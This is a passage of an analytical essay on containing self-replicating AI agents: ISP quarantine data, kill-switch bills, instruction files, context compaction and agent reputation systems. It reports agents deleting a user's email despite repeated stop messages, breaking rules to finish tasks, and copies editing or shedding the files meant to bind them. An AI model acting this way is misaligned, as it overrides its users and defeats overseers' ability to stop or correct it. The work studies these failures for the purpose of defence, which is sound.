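Zhou and Freeman argue that defenders could keep up, citing an experiment from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) with a European internet provider that had several million customers. Quarantine by the provider cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notification.

The provider put infected customers in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that could reach only 41 approved domains, such as sites with clean-up tools, webmail and online banking. Anyone who tried to browse elsewhere saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email, or no notification for 14 days. They also studied customers the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017, as well as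 two other networks where it sent no notifications.

The last column below applies the growth model to their results. It gives the doubling time at which removal would exactly match growth, assuming a constant removal rate and no reinfection. Removal would outpace a replicator that doubled more slowly.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected | Matching doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
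| Quarantine, improved message | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 3.8 days |
| Quarantine, standard message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours | 4.6 days |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 6.6 days |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 7.2 days |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no notification | 61 | 74% | 51 hours | 7.2 days |
| Business customers, no notification | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 11.2 days |

Quarantine would therefore not have been enough against a replicator that doubled every three days. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of "days", which could be either too fast for quarantine or slow enough for it to work.

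The sample was also small. The 92% represents 37 of 40 customers, and if two more had stayed infected, the matching doubling time would have been about 4.7 days. The difference from no notification was statistically significant for quarantine but not for email.

The removal rate wasn't constant either. In the improved quarantine group, 88% of the infections were gone by the fifth day, but only about two more customers' infections were removed over the next nine days. Fast early removal helps defenders because it gives most copies little time to spread, but the infections that remain can still be a problem. If even a few per cent of hosts stayed infected and connected indefinitely, each would keep producing copies, some of which would also end up on hosts that nobody cleaned. The population could then grow slowly despite a high average clean-up rate.

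A quarantined device can reach only 41 approved domains, so it can't infect the rest of the internet even if its owner never cleans it. The clean-up percentages don't measure this benefit. But customers could leave quarantine by filling in a form saying how they had fixed the problem, and the provider released everyone after 30 days. It removed the form option for customers who were quarantined repeatedly within a month.

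Most infections disappeared without any notification, partly because Mirai ran only in a device's memory and rebooting removed it. Çetin and colleagues confirmed in the laboratory that rebooting removed Mirai from seven vulnerable devices. When they reconnected the devices to the internet, most were reinfected within an hour, and a router was reinfected in under two minutes. But only five of the 97 customers quarantined earlier showed another infection in the following five months, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

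The 74% figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI replicator would disappear on its own. A replicator that survived reboots would lose far fewer copies to people restarting their devices.

Detection was also weak, because the provider quarantined only customers listed in a daily feed of infected addresses. On any one day, that feed showed about a tenth of the hosts that the researchers could see by monitoring unused addresses. If quarantine had reached only a tenth of the hosts and the rest had recovered at the rate of the group without notification, about 76% would have been clean after two weeks. The matching doubling time would have been 6.8 days, hardly better than doing nothing. A host missing from one day's feed may appear in a later one, so the real loss of effectiveness would probably be smaller.

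Internet providers are in a good position to act. Nearly 88% of the Mirai addresses recorded worldwide belonged to consumer broadband networks, where the provider knows who the customer is and can quarantine the connection without knowing which device is infected. About a third of quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which did not clean an infected camera or storage device. Around 40% disconnected a device, which did work.

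The provider bore much of the cost. About half of the quarantined customers called its help desk. In the larger quarantine group, 18 of 97 said they couldn't work, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. The walled garden was sometimes full, and the provider then sent only an email. Çetin and colleagues doubt that quarantine would easily expand to many more customers, because providers have little incentive to pay for it. Stopping a replicator on millions of devices would require that expansion. Even at this provider, which was making an effort, the number of infected customers seen each day fell only from about 150 to just under 80.

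### Kill-switch bills

Most of this is voluntary for companies and internet providers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would make part of it compulsory in the United States. The Department of Homeland Security would require certain companies to keep the ability to slow down or stop their AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

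Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

The bill is a reasonable way to ensure that a large company can turn off its own fleet, but it would be much less useful against a replicator. In 15 days, a population that doubles every three days grows 32-fold. Models small enough for ordinary hosts probably cost far less than $100 million to train, so the bill wouldn't cover them. And the developer of an open-weight model can't switch off copies that other people have already downloaded, whatever the penalty.

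The bill also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, because that incident began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Bills lapse if they haven't passed by the time a new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

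IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when it creates an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Its guidelines would help organisations track agents and verify who built them. That could make a shutdown order more useful, because the people carrying it out would know better what they had to shut down.

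### Can there be a universal switch?

Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. He recommends that organisations control their own agents and use ordinary cyber defences to keep out everyone else's. Smith (2026) also prioritises containment over kill switches in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

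Rebholz is right about copies scattered across stolen machines, because no company or government can reach all of them. His objection is weaker for agents that depend on a few companies' models. Those companies could agree to refuse to serve a particular agent, though they would have to recognise its copies, and some copies might switch to an open-weight model.

Even where a shutdown switch would work, it may be unclear who has the authority to use it. When a business builds an AI model into its software, either the business or the model's supplier could plausibly claim the right to turn it off. A supplier that stopped the model for everyone might halt a hospital's records system along with the self-replicating program. People who know the switch will cause such damage may wait too long to use it.

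According to Futurism, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, warned that the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's tests don't establish how close that point is, since their targets were easier than most real machines. But he is right that defenders have the best chance before the copies spread, when a single company may still control every host.

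Governments could prepare more drastic measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what a coordinated international halt might need and rates how ready the technology is. It gives high ratings to inspecting data centres and to data-centre-level controls such as chip off-switches, and low ratings to controls built into each chip's hardware and to monitoring or restricting consumer computers. Its low rating for checking a chip's location remotely is now somewhat dated, because developers have since demonstrated this on Nvidia's chips.

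An international order to turn off data centres could stop a replicator that needed large GPUs, but it would also stop a great deal of legitimate work and would leave home devices running. Barnett and colleagues hope that a monitoring scheme could exempt consumer computers, unless sufficiently advanced models had already spread or dangerous activities needed very little computing power. Zhou and Freeman want people to prepare for a world in which slow replicators on such devices "are here to stay".

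## Instruction files as a way to bind copies

An instruction file is the easiest way to give every copy of a program the same rules. A person writes the rules in ordinary language and saves them in a file that is copied along with the program. Programmers already use such files widely for coding agents. McMillan (2026) reports in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that more than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md.

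### How the rules reach the model

The harness, not the language model, reads the instruction file from disk when a session starts and adds its text to the context, which is the model's entire input. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes the order of the context in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's system prompt comes first. A message in the user's name follows, containing the user's personal instruction file, the project's CLAUDE.md, and a preface telling the model to follow both exactly. The user's request comes next. Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, inserts AGENTS.md in the same way but without the emphatic preface.

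The model chooses its next step by weighing all this text together, and the harness doesn't check whether that step follows the file. Anthropic's documentation describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic recommends using a hook, a check that the harness runs before an action, to block the action whatever the model decides.

Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that a sentence hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. An instruction file gets the higher rank because the harness presents it as coming from the user, while anything the agent reads later, such as a web page or a program's code, arrives as tool output.

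OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, keeps operating rules in AGENTS.md and the agent's tone and opinions in SOUL.md. Its documentation advises against putting security policy in SOUL.md and includes a prompt that tells the agent to rewrite that file.

### What a copy can do with its file

A text file of a few kilobytes can be copied exactly, so a child can start with the same rules as its parent. Whether those rules have any effect depends on what the child and its harness do with the file.

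A copy may edit the instruction file meant to bind it. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) lists people, the agent itself and other software on the machine as possible editors of such files. In an experiment described in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the only protection in the agent's SOUL.md was its last line, "Don't modify this file. Read only." Just above that line was an instruction to update the files that served as the agent's memory. Conway's Automaton locks its inherited constitution against edits, which is safer.

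A copy may also start without the file. McMillan measured the effect using a rule that every function (a named block of code) must begin with a particular comment. Claude Code added the comment to 67.7% of functions when it had the file and to none of 524 functions when it didn't, so a copy without the file would have lost this rule completely.

Different harnesses may load the same files differently. In McMillan's tests, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md automatically but ignored AGENTS.md unless a line in CLAUDE.md imported it. Anthropic's documentation also describes setups in which AGENTS.md loads in place of CLAUDE.md. A replicator with both files could therefore follow different rules on two hosts even if neither file had changed.

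Copies that load the same instruction file in the same way can still behave differently. *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let it build up memories, and then restored the original description. The agent didn't return to its original behaviour. This was a small test on an older model, gpt-4.1-mini, but it suggests that a defender can't reset a long-running copy just by replacing its file.

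### How often agents follow the file

The broadest evidence comes from real software projects. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made under them. One language model picked out explicit instructions whose effects should be visible in the code, and another wrote a script to check each instruction. The researchers could test 2,053 instructions on at least one relevant commit.

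The average instruction had a compliance rate of 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. This split is partly an artefact, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were still at one extreme or the other.

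These figures are rough, because when one of the researchers checked 94 of the scripts by hand, only 71.3% tested the right thing. Some errors raised measured compliance and others lowered it. The study also didn't test agents without the file, so an agent that would have used the required naming style anyway counted as obedient. It had to leave out rules such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for mistakes in code), because you can't tell from the finished code whether the agent ran it. Some rules that matter for a replicator have the same problem, such as a rule that a copy must ask before renting a server, because the server looks the same whether or not the copy asked.

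McMillan's experiment did include a comparison without the instruction file. It covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these made a detectable difference, and compliance stayed between 60% and 68%. The task mattered more, with compliance at 45% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar and 71% when it built a new analytics page.

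Compliance also fell during a session, with each additional function lowering the odds by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that followed a rule 75% of the time would follow it about 56% of the time after 15 more functions. The fall wasn't steady, and one of the three long tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs an independent test.

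About a third of the functions lacked the required comment, even though the rule was trivial. A written rule can therefore fail even when the agent has nothing to gain by breaking it.

Suppose an operator's file contains the rule "Never run more than three copies." It can fail in four ways, which need different repairs:

| Failure | What a copy does | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from view | Starts a fourth copy because a summary left the rule out | Insert the rule again |
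| Outweighed | Reads the rule, but starts a fourth copy to finish its task | Use a model that gives rules more weight, or enforce the limit |
| Misread | Takes three as its personal allowance, as does each of its children | Reword the rule |
| Out of date | Stops at three although the operator now needs ten | Correct the file on every host |

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta. According to her account, which Willison reproduced, she had told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during this step.

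Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to delete email in bulk. One command was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

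If Yue's explanation is right, the model couldn't see the original instruction. The screenshots don't show whether it saw the stop messages while it was working. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished, or the model may have received them and given the clean-up more weight.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions whose summary had lost the instruction and in 8% of those whose summary had kept it.

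When the user's next message restated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails. A distortion like that could explain why restating the rule helped only partly.

### What summaries leave out

Yue's case is part of a wider pattern. Wang and colleagues tested several summarising methods on long chats, tool use and research tasks, and on average only 17% of such instructions survived. Fewer survived when the history was longer. In one set of transcripts, about 90% survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as it grew to 100,000.

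In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was fully visible in its context, but after the context was compacted into a summary, models broke the rules 30% of the time. In a larger set of episodes, some with deliberate attempts to get the rule removed, agents never broke a rule that had survived the summary but broke 38% of those that had not. Chen used very short summaries, so the rates in ordinary use may be lower.

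Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it used its own summaries, but in 53% when it used a DeepSeek model's. A replicator that had a different model write its summaries to save money could therefore break its rules more often, even if it kept the same model for its decisions.

Compaction raised the violation rate by 6 percentage points for general safety norms, such as not leaking secrets, and by 50 points for company-specific rules. The general norms held up better because models learn many of them in training. An operator's limit on the number of copies would probably fare like a company-specific rule, since a model would get it only from the instruction file.

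*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in leading models on long programming tasks. In one test, the agent had to rebuild an existing program and was forbidden to copy it, use the internet or wrap the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

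More frequent compaction barely affected the quality of most of the models' work, because they could reread their earlier files on disk. An operator who judged such an agent only by its output might not notice that it had lost its rules.

This gives rules in a file an advantage over chat instructions like Yue's, because the harness can reload the file from disk after compaction. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), Claude Code automatically reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md, but reloads a subfolder's file only when the agent next reads something in that subfolder. Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Reinserting the rule after each summary also eliminated violations in the main test. Both remedies depend on the harness, so a replicator could lose them by moving to a simpler harness.

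### Rules that a model reads and breaks

An agent may break a rule to finish a task even when the rule is in its context. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks they couldn't finish without breaking a rule. For example, an agent had to make a payment that still lacked one of its two required signatures. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the only way to comply with the rule was to stop and report back.

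The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document that the request pointed to. In some runs, the harness also pressed the agent to finish, with an instruction at the start and up to six reminders. The average violation rates over 13,968 runs, which also included control tasks, were:

| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
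| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of cases where agents under pressure broke a rule from the documents, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. Another model reviewed 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification.

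Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Because every task forced a conflict between the rule and the goal, these rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. They are more relevant to a replicator whose harness keeps prompting it to continue and whose maker isn't there to answer questions.

An instruction file is closer to a rule in the user's request, because the harness inserts it as a user message. If a host's owner left a notice on the machine forbidding programs to copy themselves, the model would read it as tool output, much like the internal documents. On this evidence, a replicator would be considerably more likely to follow its maker's rules than those of the host's owner.

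A rule can also lose its influence when the agent is under no pressure to finish a task. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 103 scenarios. The user set a task with a safety rule, talked about other things for a while, and then asked the agent to resume the task. The long conversations were only about 6,000 tokens long and still included the rule.

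After a long conversation, GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs if the user didn't repeat the rule, and in 1.0% if the user did. After a short conversation, the rate was 1.0% either way. Shen and colleagues also counted the cases in which a model did the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. This happened at a rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5, and the rate ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. A tool that found the relevant rule and showed it to Qwen3.5-4B again cut that model's rate to 3.7%.

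Small risks add up over a long run. If the chance of breaking a rule is at least $\epsilon$ at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ opportunities satisfies

$$P \ge 1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n$$

If a copy has a 1% chance of violating its instructions at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation is about 63% after 100 opportunities and 95% after 300. This total doesn't approach 100% if the chance at each opportunity shrinks quickly enough, for example because someone fixes the cause of each near miss, but an unattended copy has nobody to do that.

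### Misread and outdated rules

Misreading has the least evidence behind it. Lee and colleagues labelled the harness's reminders as not coming from the user, and agents mistook one for the user's permission in only 4 of 91 reviewed violations. The scripts that Voria and colleagues used to check compliance accidentally provide better examples. The model that wrote them often mistook an example for the rule, treating a filename meant to illustrate a convention as the only acceptable name. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, was fairly small, and newer ones probably make this mistake less often.

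Replication can make a clear rule ambiguous. "Never run more than three copies" is easy to understand when there is one program. If each copy applies the limit separately and starts three children, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 copies after three generations. Words such as "you" and "this machine" also become ambiguous once a program has moved. The operator could specify three copies in total, but each copy would then need a way to count the others.

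Outdated rules in an instruction file do harm because agents follow them. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the working code used another, as happens when a team changes its methods but not the file. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol on these projects. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

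This 90.1% is much higher than the compliance rates found by McMillan and by Voria and colleagues. One likely reason is that Xu and Wu's agents had to choose some convention anyway, and the file specified which one. In McMillan's study, adding the comment was an extra step that the agent could omit.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, giving existing code priority over documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. This is convenient for programmers, but it also means that two copies can behave in nearly opposite ways if their files differ by one sentence.

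People often don't update instruction files. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after their first version. A company can correct an outdated file across its own fleet, but a copy on a stranger's machine keeps the rules it left with, and the more reliably it follows them, the longer it will keep applying a rule that nobody wants any more. Copies could fetch current rules from a website, as agents on the social network Moltbook do, but whoever controlled the website could then change the rules for all of them.

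### What files do well

Instruction files can use very few tokens. The rules that Chen reinserted after each summary took up about 47. A person who finds a copy can also read its instruction file and learn in a few minutes what its maker wanted it to do, which is impossible with a file of weights. A harness that switches to another company's model loses the old model's trained values but can give the new model the same text. The new model may follow that text much less reliably, though, given the gap between GLM 5.3 and gpt-oss-120b.

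The biggest advantage of instruction files is that they can express rules that no permission system can. A permission system allows or blocks actions based on details a computer can check, such as an address, an amount or a filename. It can stop an agent from emailing outsiders, but it can't determine whether an email to a permitted customer is misleading. A rule like "Don't mislead the people you trade with" requires judgement about meaning, so the realistic alternatives to writing it down are training the model to follow it or having someone review every message. Other rules in these files could be enforced as permissions, and the case for relying on text alone is weaker for those.

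A replicator may also have a practical reason to keep its instruction file, which usually contains useful information, such as how to build and run the software, alongside the rules. Voria and colleagues cite one study that associated AGENTS.md with 28.6% shorter running times, and another that found such files raised costs by about 20%. If copies work better with the file, those that lose it by accident may do worse than the rest. But a copy that can edit its own file could keep the useful information and delete the rules.

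## Agreements among agents and among the people who run them

Nobody enforces an instruction file once a copy has left its operator's machines, but the other parties to an agreement can stop dealing with a program that breaks it. That threat can make even a purely selfish program keep the agreement if the parties expect to deal with each other again, can recognise each other, and can impose a loss larger than the gain from cheating.

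### Repeated dealings

Suppose two agents agree to lend each other computing time every day. If both keep the agreement, each gains 3 credits a day. If one borrows without lending, it gains 5 and its partner gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent gains more that day by cheating, whatever the other does.

Let $\delta$ be the chance that the two will trade again after any given day, and suppose each agent lends until the other cheats and never lends again after that. Write $R = 3$ for the daily gain when both are honest, $T = 5$ for cheating an honest partner and $P = 1$ for mutual cheating. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

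$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

If $\delta$ is 0.9, an honest agent can expect 30 credits in total and a cheat only 14. If $\delta$ is 0.4, the honest agent can expect 5 and the cheat about 5.7, so the agreement fails. A copy whose credits run out tomorrow has a $\delta$ near zero, so it has little reason to stay honest.

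The same condition compares a gain with a loss. Cheating brings $g = T - R = 2$ credits at once and costs the cheat its future trade, which at $\delta = 0.9$ is worth

$$L = \frac{\delta(R-P)}{1-\delta} = \frac{0.9 \times 2}{0.1} = 18$$

The agreement holds as long as $L$ is at least $g$. But this assumes that the victim knows who cheated. If it can identify the cheater only one time in ten, the expected loss is 1.8 credits and cheating is profitable.

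### What a new name costs

A program that can change its name doesn't have to accept the loss of 18. If a new identity costs $k$, and other agents treat strangers as well as they treat old partners, a cheat can pay $k$ and start again. The agreement then holds only if

$$g \le \min(L, k)$$

If a new name costs half a credit ($k = 0.5$), an agent that cheats a partner every day under a new name earns 4.5 credits a day, while an honest one earns 3. However valuable a good reputation is, an agent that ruins it loses no more than the cost of replacing it. Copying makes this worse because a replicator produces new instances anyway, and each can present itself as a stranger.

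Friedman and Resnick studied the problem for people on the internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They showed that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a reputation, and proved that, under their assumptions, no other arrangement allows much more cooperation. In the lending example, suppose strangers get 1 credit on their first day instead of 3. Cheaters now lose 2.5 credits by starting again, or 2.25 after allowing for the chance that there is no next day, which is slightly more than the 2 they gain by cheating.

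Honest newcomers have to go through this probation too, which is a heavy burden on a population that grows by copying. If the number of copies doubles every three days and none stop running, about 90% of them are less than ten days old, so a ten-day probation would leave those copies with no standing to lose.

When new names are easy to create, one program can also pose as many at the same time. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of an agent with four identities, three of which file glowing reports about the fourth. To another agent checking the fourth identity's record, the reports seem to come from three separate customers.

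Douceur asked whether participants could, without a central authority, detect one machine posing as many, for instance by making every identity solve a puzzle at the same moment. Even then, a machine with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. If the weakest participant is a cheap TV box, one data-centre GPU could pass as about 50,000. If the puzzles don't all run at once, a single machine can solve them one after another and pass as any number of participants.

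Even a perfect test of this kind would only count machines. A replicator with one copy on each of 1,000 hosts would pass without cheating and get 1,000 votes.

### Registries of agents

A registry is meant to make agents' identifiers harder to replace. It lists each agent's identifier and public key, and the agent proves that the identifier is its own by signing a challenge, as a chip does in attestation.

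A secret key in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as an API key, so a hundred copies of an agent can use the same identity. An agent can also generate a hundred keys and register them all. A registry therefore needs two unforgeable things that it doesn't produce itself, a chip that prevents the key from being copied and something scarce to tie each registration to, such as a passport or a bank account.

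Stolen credentials are a further problem. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, mentions a breach that exposed the API tokens of 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook. Anyone who held a token could presumably have posted under that agent's name and used up whatever reputation it had.

Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent's identifier to it. An agent that checks references could then ignore three endorsements that lead back to the same owner. More importantly, sanctions would fall on somebody who can't easily start again. An agent's name may cost half a credit, but an owner expelled from a marketplace would need a new legal identity to return. Payment companies are already close to this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to buy things, and both the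 shop and the bank that issued the card can see that an agent made the purchase. That bank has already checked the cardholder's identity.

Outside such schemes, technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Companies that host agents can identify their own customers' agents, but an agent run at home has no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled by giving websites free certificates for encrypted connections. Nobody has the funding or standing to do the same for agents.

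Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because the issuer can't reach everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for long-running agents. But quick expiry is useful against a replicator, because the credential lapses unless it is renewed.

Registries could put pressure on replicators that sell services if customers refuse to buy from unregistered agents. They don't affect a copy that runs on a hijacked machine and never deals with anyone who would check its registration.

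Ruan's paper suggests how far off all this is. He used the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons to list 64 functions that a society of agents would need, and found at most 19% of them in the ecosystem around OpenClaw. The percentage means little, because it depends on a theory that not everyone accepts and on one author's scoring of public documents. But he describes plenty of technical infrastructure, including open registries of skills, and almost no active governance, which fits what Reid and colleagues found. Ruan also warns against designing enforcement on the assumption that agents will comply with norms, since some of them will treat institutions as obstacles.

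### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People set up the agents, which then post, comment and vote. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Registering an agent took a single request to the site, and a person then confirmed the registration by email and with a post on X.

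Researchers disagree about how many people were behind the agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, only eight of which had more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Both counts may be right, since they cover different sets of agents, but the conclusion about bot farms is too strong because one person could have opened many of the X accounts. About 71% of the accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers.

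Whether the agents enforced norms on each other is also disputed. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, and found instructional words such as "run", "must" or "how to" in 18.4% of the posts. Replies to those posts were more often cautions, and slightly less often endorsements, than replies to other posts.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's phrase "norm enforcement" suggests. The researchers classed a post as instructional if it contained even one word such as "should", so many of those posts were probably harmless. They also identified cautions by keywords, such as "unsafe" and "risky". They acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out an instruction, or whether a warning ever stopped an agent from doing so.

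Zerhoudi and colleagues found very few downvotes. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084, roughly one for every 6,200 comments. Downvotes on posts equaled 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The researchers found no evidence of agents enforcing community norms.

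The two results are compatible, because Manik and Wang compared two groups of posts, and cautions can be more common in one group while being rare in both. There is some tension with another of Zerhoudi and colleagues' results, in which a classifier labelled only 0.01% of the relations between messages as conflicts. A reply such as "don't do this" ought to count as a conflict, although a classifier trained on human arguments might miss a politely worded warning. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as enforcement. A cautioning reply takes nothing from its recipient, so in the lending example a cheat would still gain 2 credits.

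### Hard limits and soft guidance

Agents on Moltbook fetched a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to date six changes, and compared behaviour before and after each one. Their conclusion was that hard constraints work at once, while soft guidance has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. These are four of the changes:

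| Change (2026) | Before and after | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February: new agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day | First-day actions per agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 | Posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, still above the cap |
| 14 February: written rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day | Their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% |
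| 25 February: agents must solve a maths puzzle before a post becomes public | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share of spam nearly doubled | The site relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time |
| About 1 March: new checklist with the rule "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day | The later figure covers only four days and follows a surge |

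The "hard" group mixes enforced limits with norms. The rules of 14 February and 1 March were only sentences in a file. Even the numerical caps may not have been firmly enforced. New agents averaged 3.6 posts on their first day under a cap of three, so some must have exceeded it. An earlier limit, from 31 January, of 100 comments a day with a 20-second wait between them had no visible effect. The most active agent in the data made 58,995 posts and comments, usually a fraction of a second apart, which would be unlikely if the server had enforced a limit.

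The effects are also uncertain, because much else was changing. The shares in the table imply that total posts in the main community fell by about 80% around 14 February, from some 59,000 a day to 12,000. If cryptocurrency posts had kept their old share, they would still have fallen to about 4,700 a day, so the rule can account for only 500 or 600 of the nearly 20,000 daily cryptocurrency posts that disappeared. After the cap of 8 February, new agents averaged less than half a comment on their first day. A limit of 20 can't explain so large a fall, and comments were falling sharply across the whole site that week.

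The evidence about the checklist is thin too. Moltbook had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but they mostly didn't. When upvoting became a checklist step in March, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The same checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but in the four days of data, authors took part in their own threads slightly less than before. Zerhoudi and colleagues may well be right that agents carry out steps more reliably than advice, but the Moltbook data don't establish this. The data also can't show that enforced limits work better than norms, because the study didn't separate the two.

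### An agreement to cheat

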